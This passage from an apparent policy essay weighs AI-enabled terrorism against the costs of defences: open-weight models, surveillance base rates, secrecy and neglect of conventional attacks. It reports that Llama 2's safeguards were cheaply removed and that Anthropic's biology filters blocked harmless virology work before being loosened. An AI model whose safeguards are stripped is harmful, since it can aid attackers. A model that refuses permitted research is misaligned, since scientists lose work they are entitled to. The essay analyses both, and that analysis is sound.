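CSIS reports that the website Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generating models on 26 May 2026. The problem is smaller than this number suggests, because many of the models are small or are variants of the same few originals. Only the most capable models matter for catastrophic risk, but one could be enough. Removing a model's safeguards can also be very cheap. According to Wells, researchers removed those of Meta's Llama 2 in October 2023 for less than $200.

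One country's rules aren't enough, because if only American companies had to test their models before releasing the weights, a terrorist could download a Chinese one. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Juelich's findings led to calls for the United States and China to act jointly.

A developer can remove dangerous data before training an open-weight model, test the model before release, or decide not to publish the weights. Once the weights are public, the remaining defences are those that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as DNA screening, ordinary police work, and preparations for an epidemic. These would also help against attackers who don't use AI, so their value depends less on AI's effect on terrorism.

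### Blocked research and surveillance

Safeguards against biological weapons can hinder scientists who study disease. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer requests on some sensitive topics. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The share was presumably much higher for virologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the filters are designed to catch.

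*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic thought most of the earlier blocks did more harm than good. Verification programmes can help scientists whose work is still blocked, but a well-known institute will probably find it easier to prove its good intentions than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country.

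Surveillance can do harm on a larger scale. Privacy International, a campaign group, warns that AI systems for counter-terrorism collect intrusive data, produce unreliable risk scores and can discriminate if their data are biased. Even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people, because terrorists are rare. If 500 people in a country of 50 million were planning terrorist violence, and a system classified 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else correctly, it would flag 495 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a plotter. If the police were looking for just five people who wanted a global catastrophe, only about one flagged person in 100,000 would be one of them.

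Officials may also trust a computer's score more than they should. CSIS suggests that one of the greatest long-term dangers may be that governments misuse AI in the name of counter-terrorism, turning systems built to find terrorists into tools for political control. Political repression with AI is itself a malicious use, so a badly designed defence against terrorist use could make repression easier. Byman and Subrahmanian recommend independent audits, judicial review and open oversight.

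### Secrecy and neglected threats

Secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge whether these costs are worthwhile. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but removes some sensitive details, and it aims to have independent experts review the reports. Its policy now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of setting out fixed safety levels. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. Some secrecy is necessary, but if a company decides both what counts as a good argument and which parts outsiders may read, the public has to take a great deal on trust.

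Focusing on catastrophes can also draw attention away from more likely attacks. Breaking Defense notes that AI companies have hired many specialists in CBRN weapons over the past year but have done comparatively little about conventional ones. Brobst compares the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, with the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed five. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. The comparison shows how much skill can matter, but the Oklahoma City bombers had military training, built a far larger bomb and did not use AI.

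Heath found that none of the main safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk, though the companies ban terrorist use in their general rules and some test their models for extremist content. Heath has a stake in more testing because he consults for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company in this field. But GAO's covert tests support his view that the current rules do too little about ordinary attacks.

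The same safeguards also won't work against every kind of extremist. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) compares jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic extremists, and finds that they use the same AI tools in different ways. Filters that look for well-known names, slogans or open calls to violence miss much of the material these groups produce. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to test for these differences and share warnings with social media companies and outside researchers.

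Brobst's remedies would have their own drawbacks. He wants companies to work with the police to identify accounts used for illicit activities even when the conversations break no rules, which would expose more innocent people to surveillance. He also wants companies to tighten safeguards on translating weapons manuals, which could hinder soldiers, journalists and historians.

Companies can pay more attention to bombings without weakening their protection against biological weapons. Account checks and monitoring can help with both, although the two compete for money and staff in hiring and testing. Tests for terrorist use are also becoming easier to repeat. Earlier academic studies were one-offs, such as a 2024 study at West Point that put 2,250 requests to five AI platforms. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism announced a counter-terrorism benchmark, which could let researchers compare one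 model with the next.
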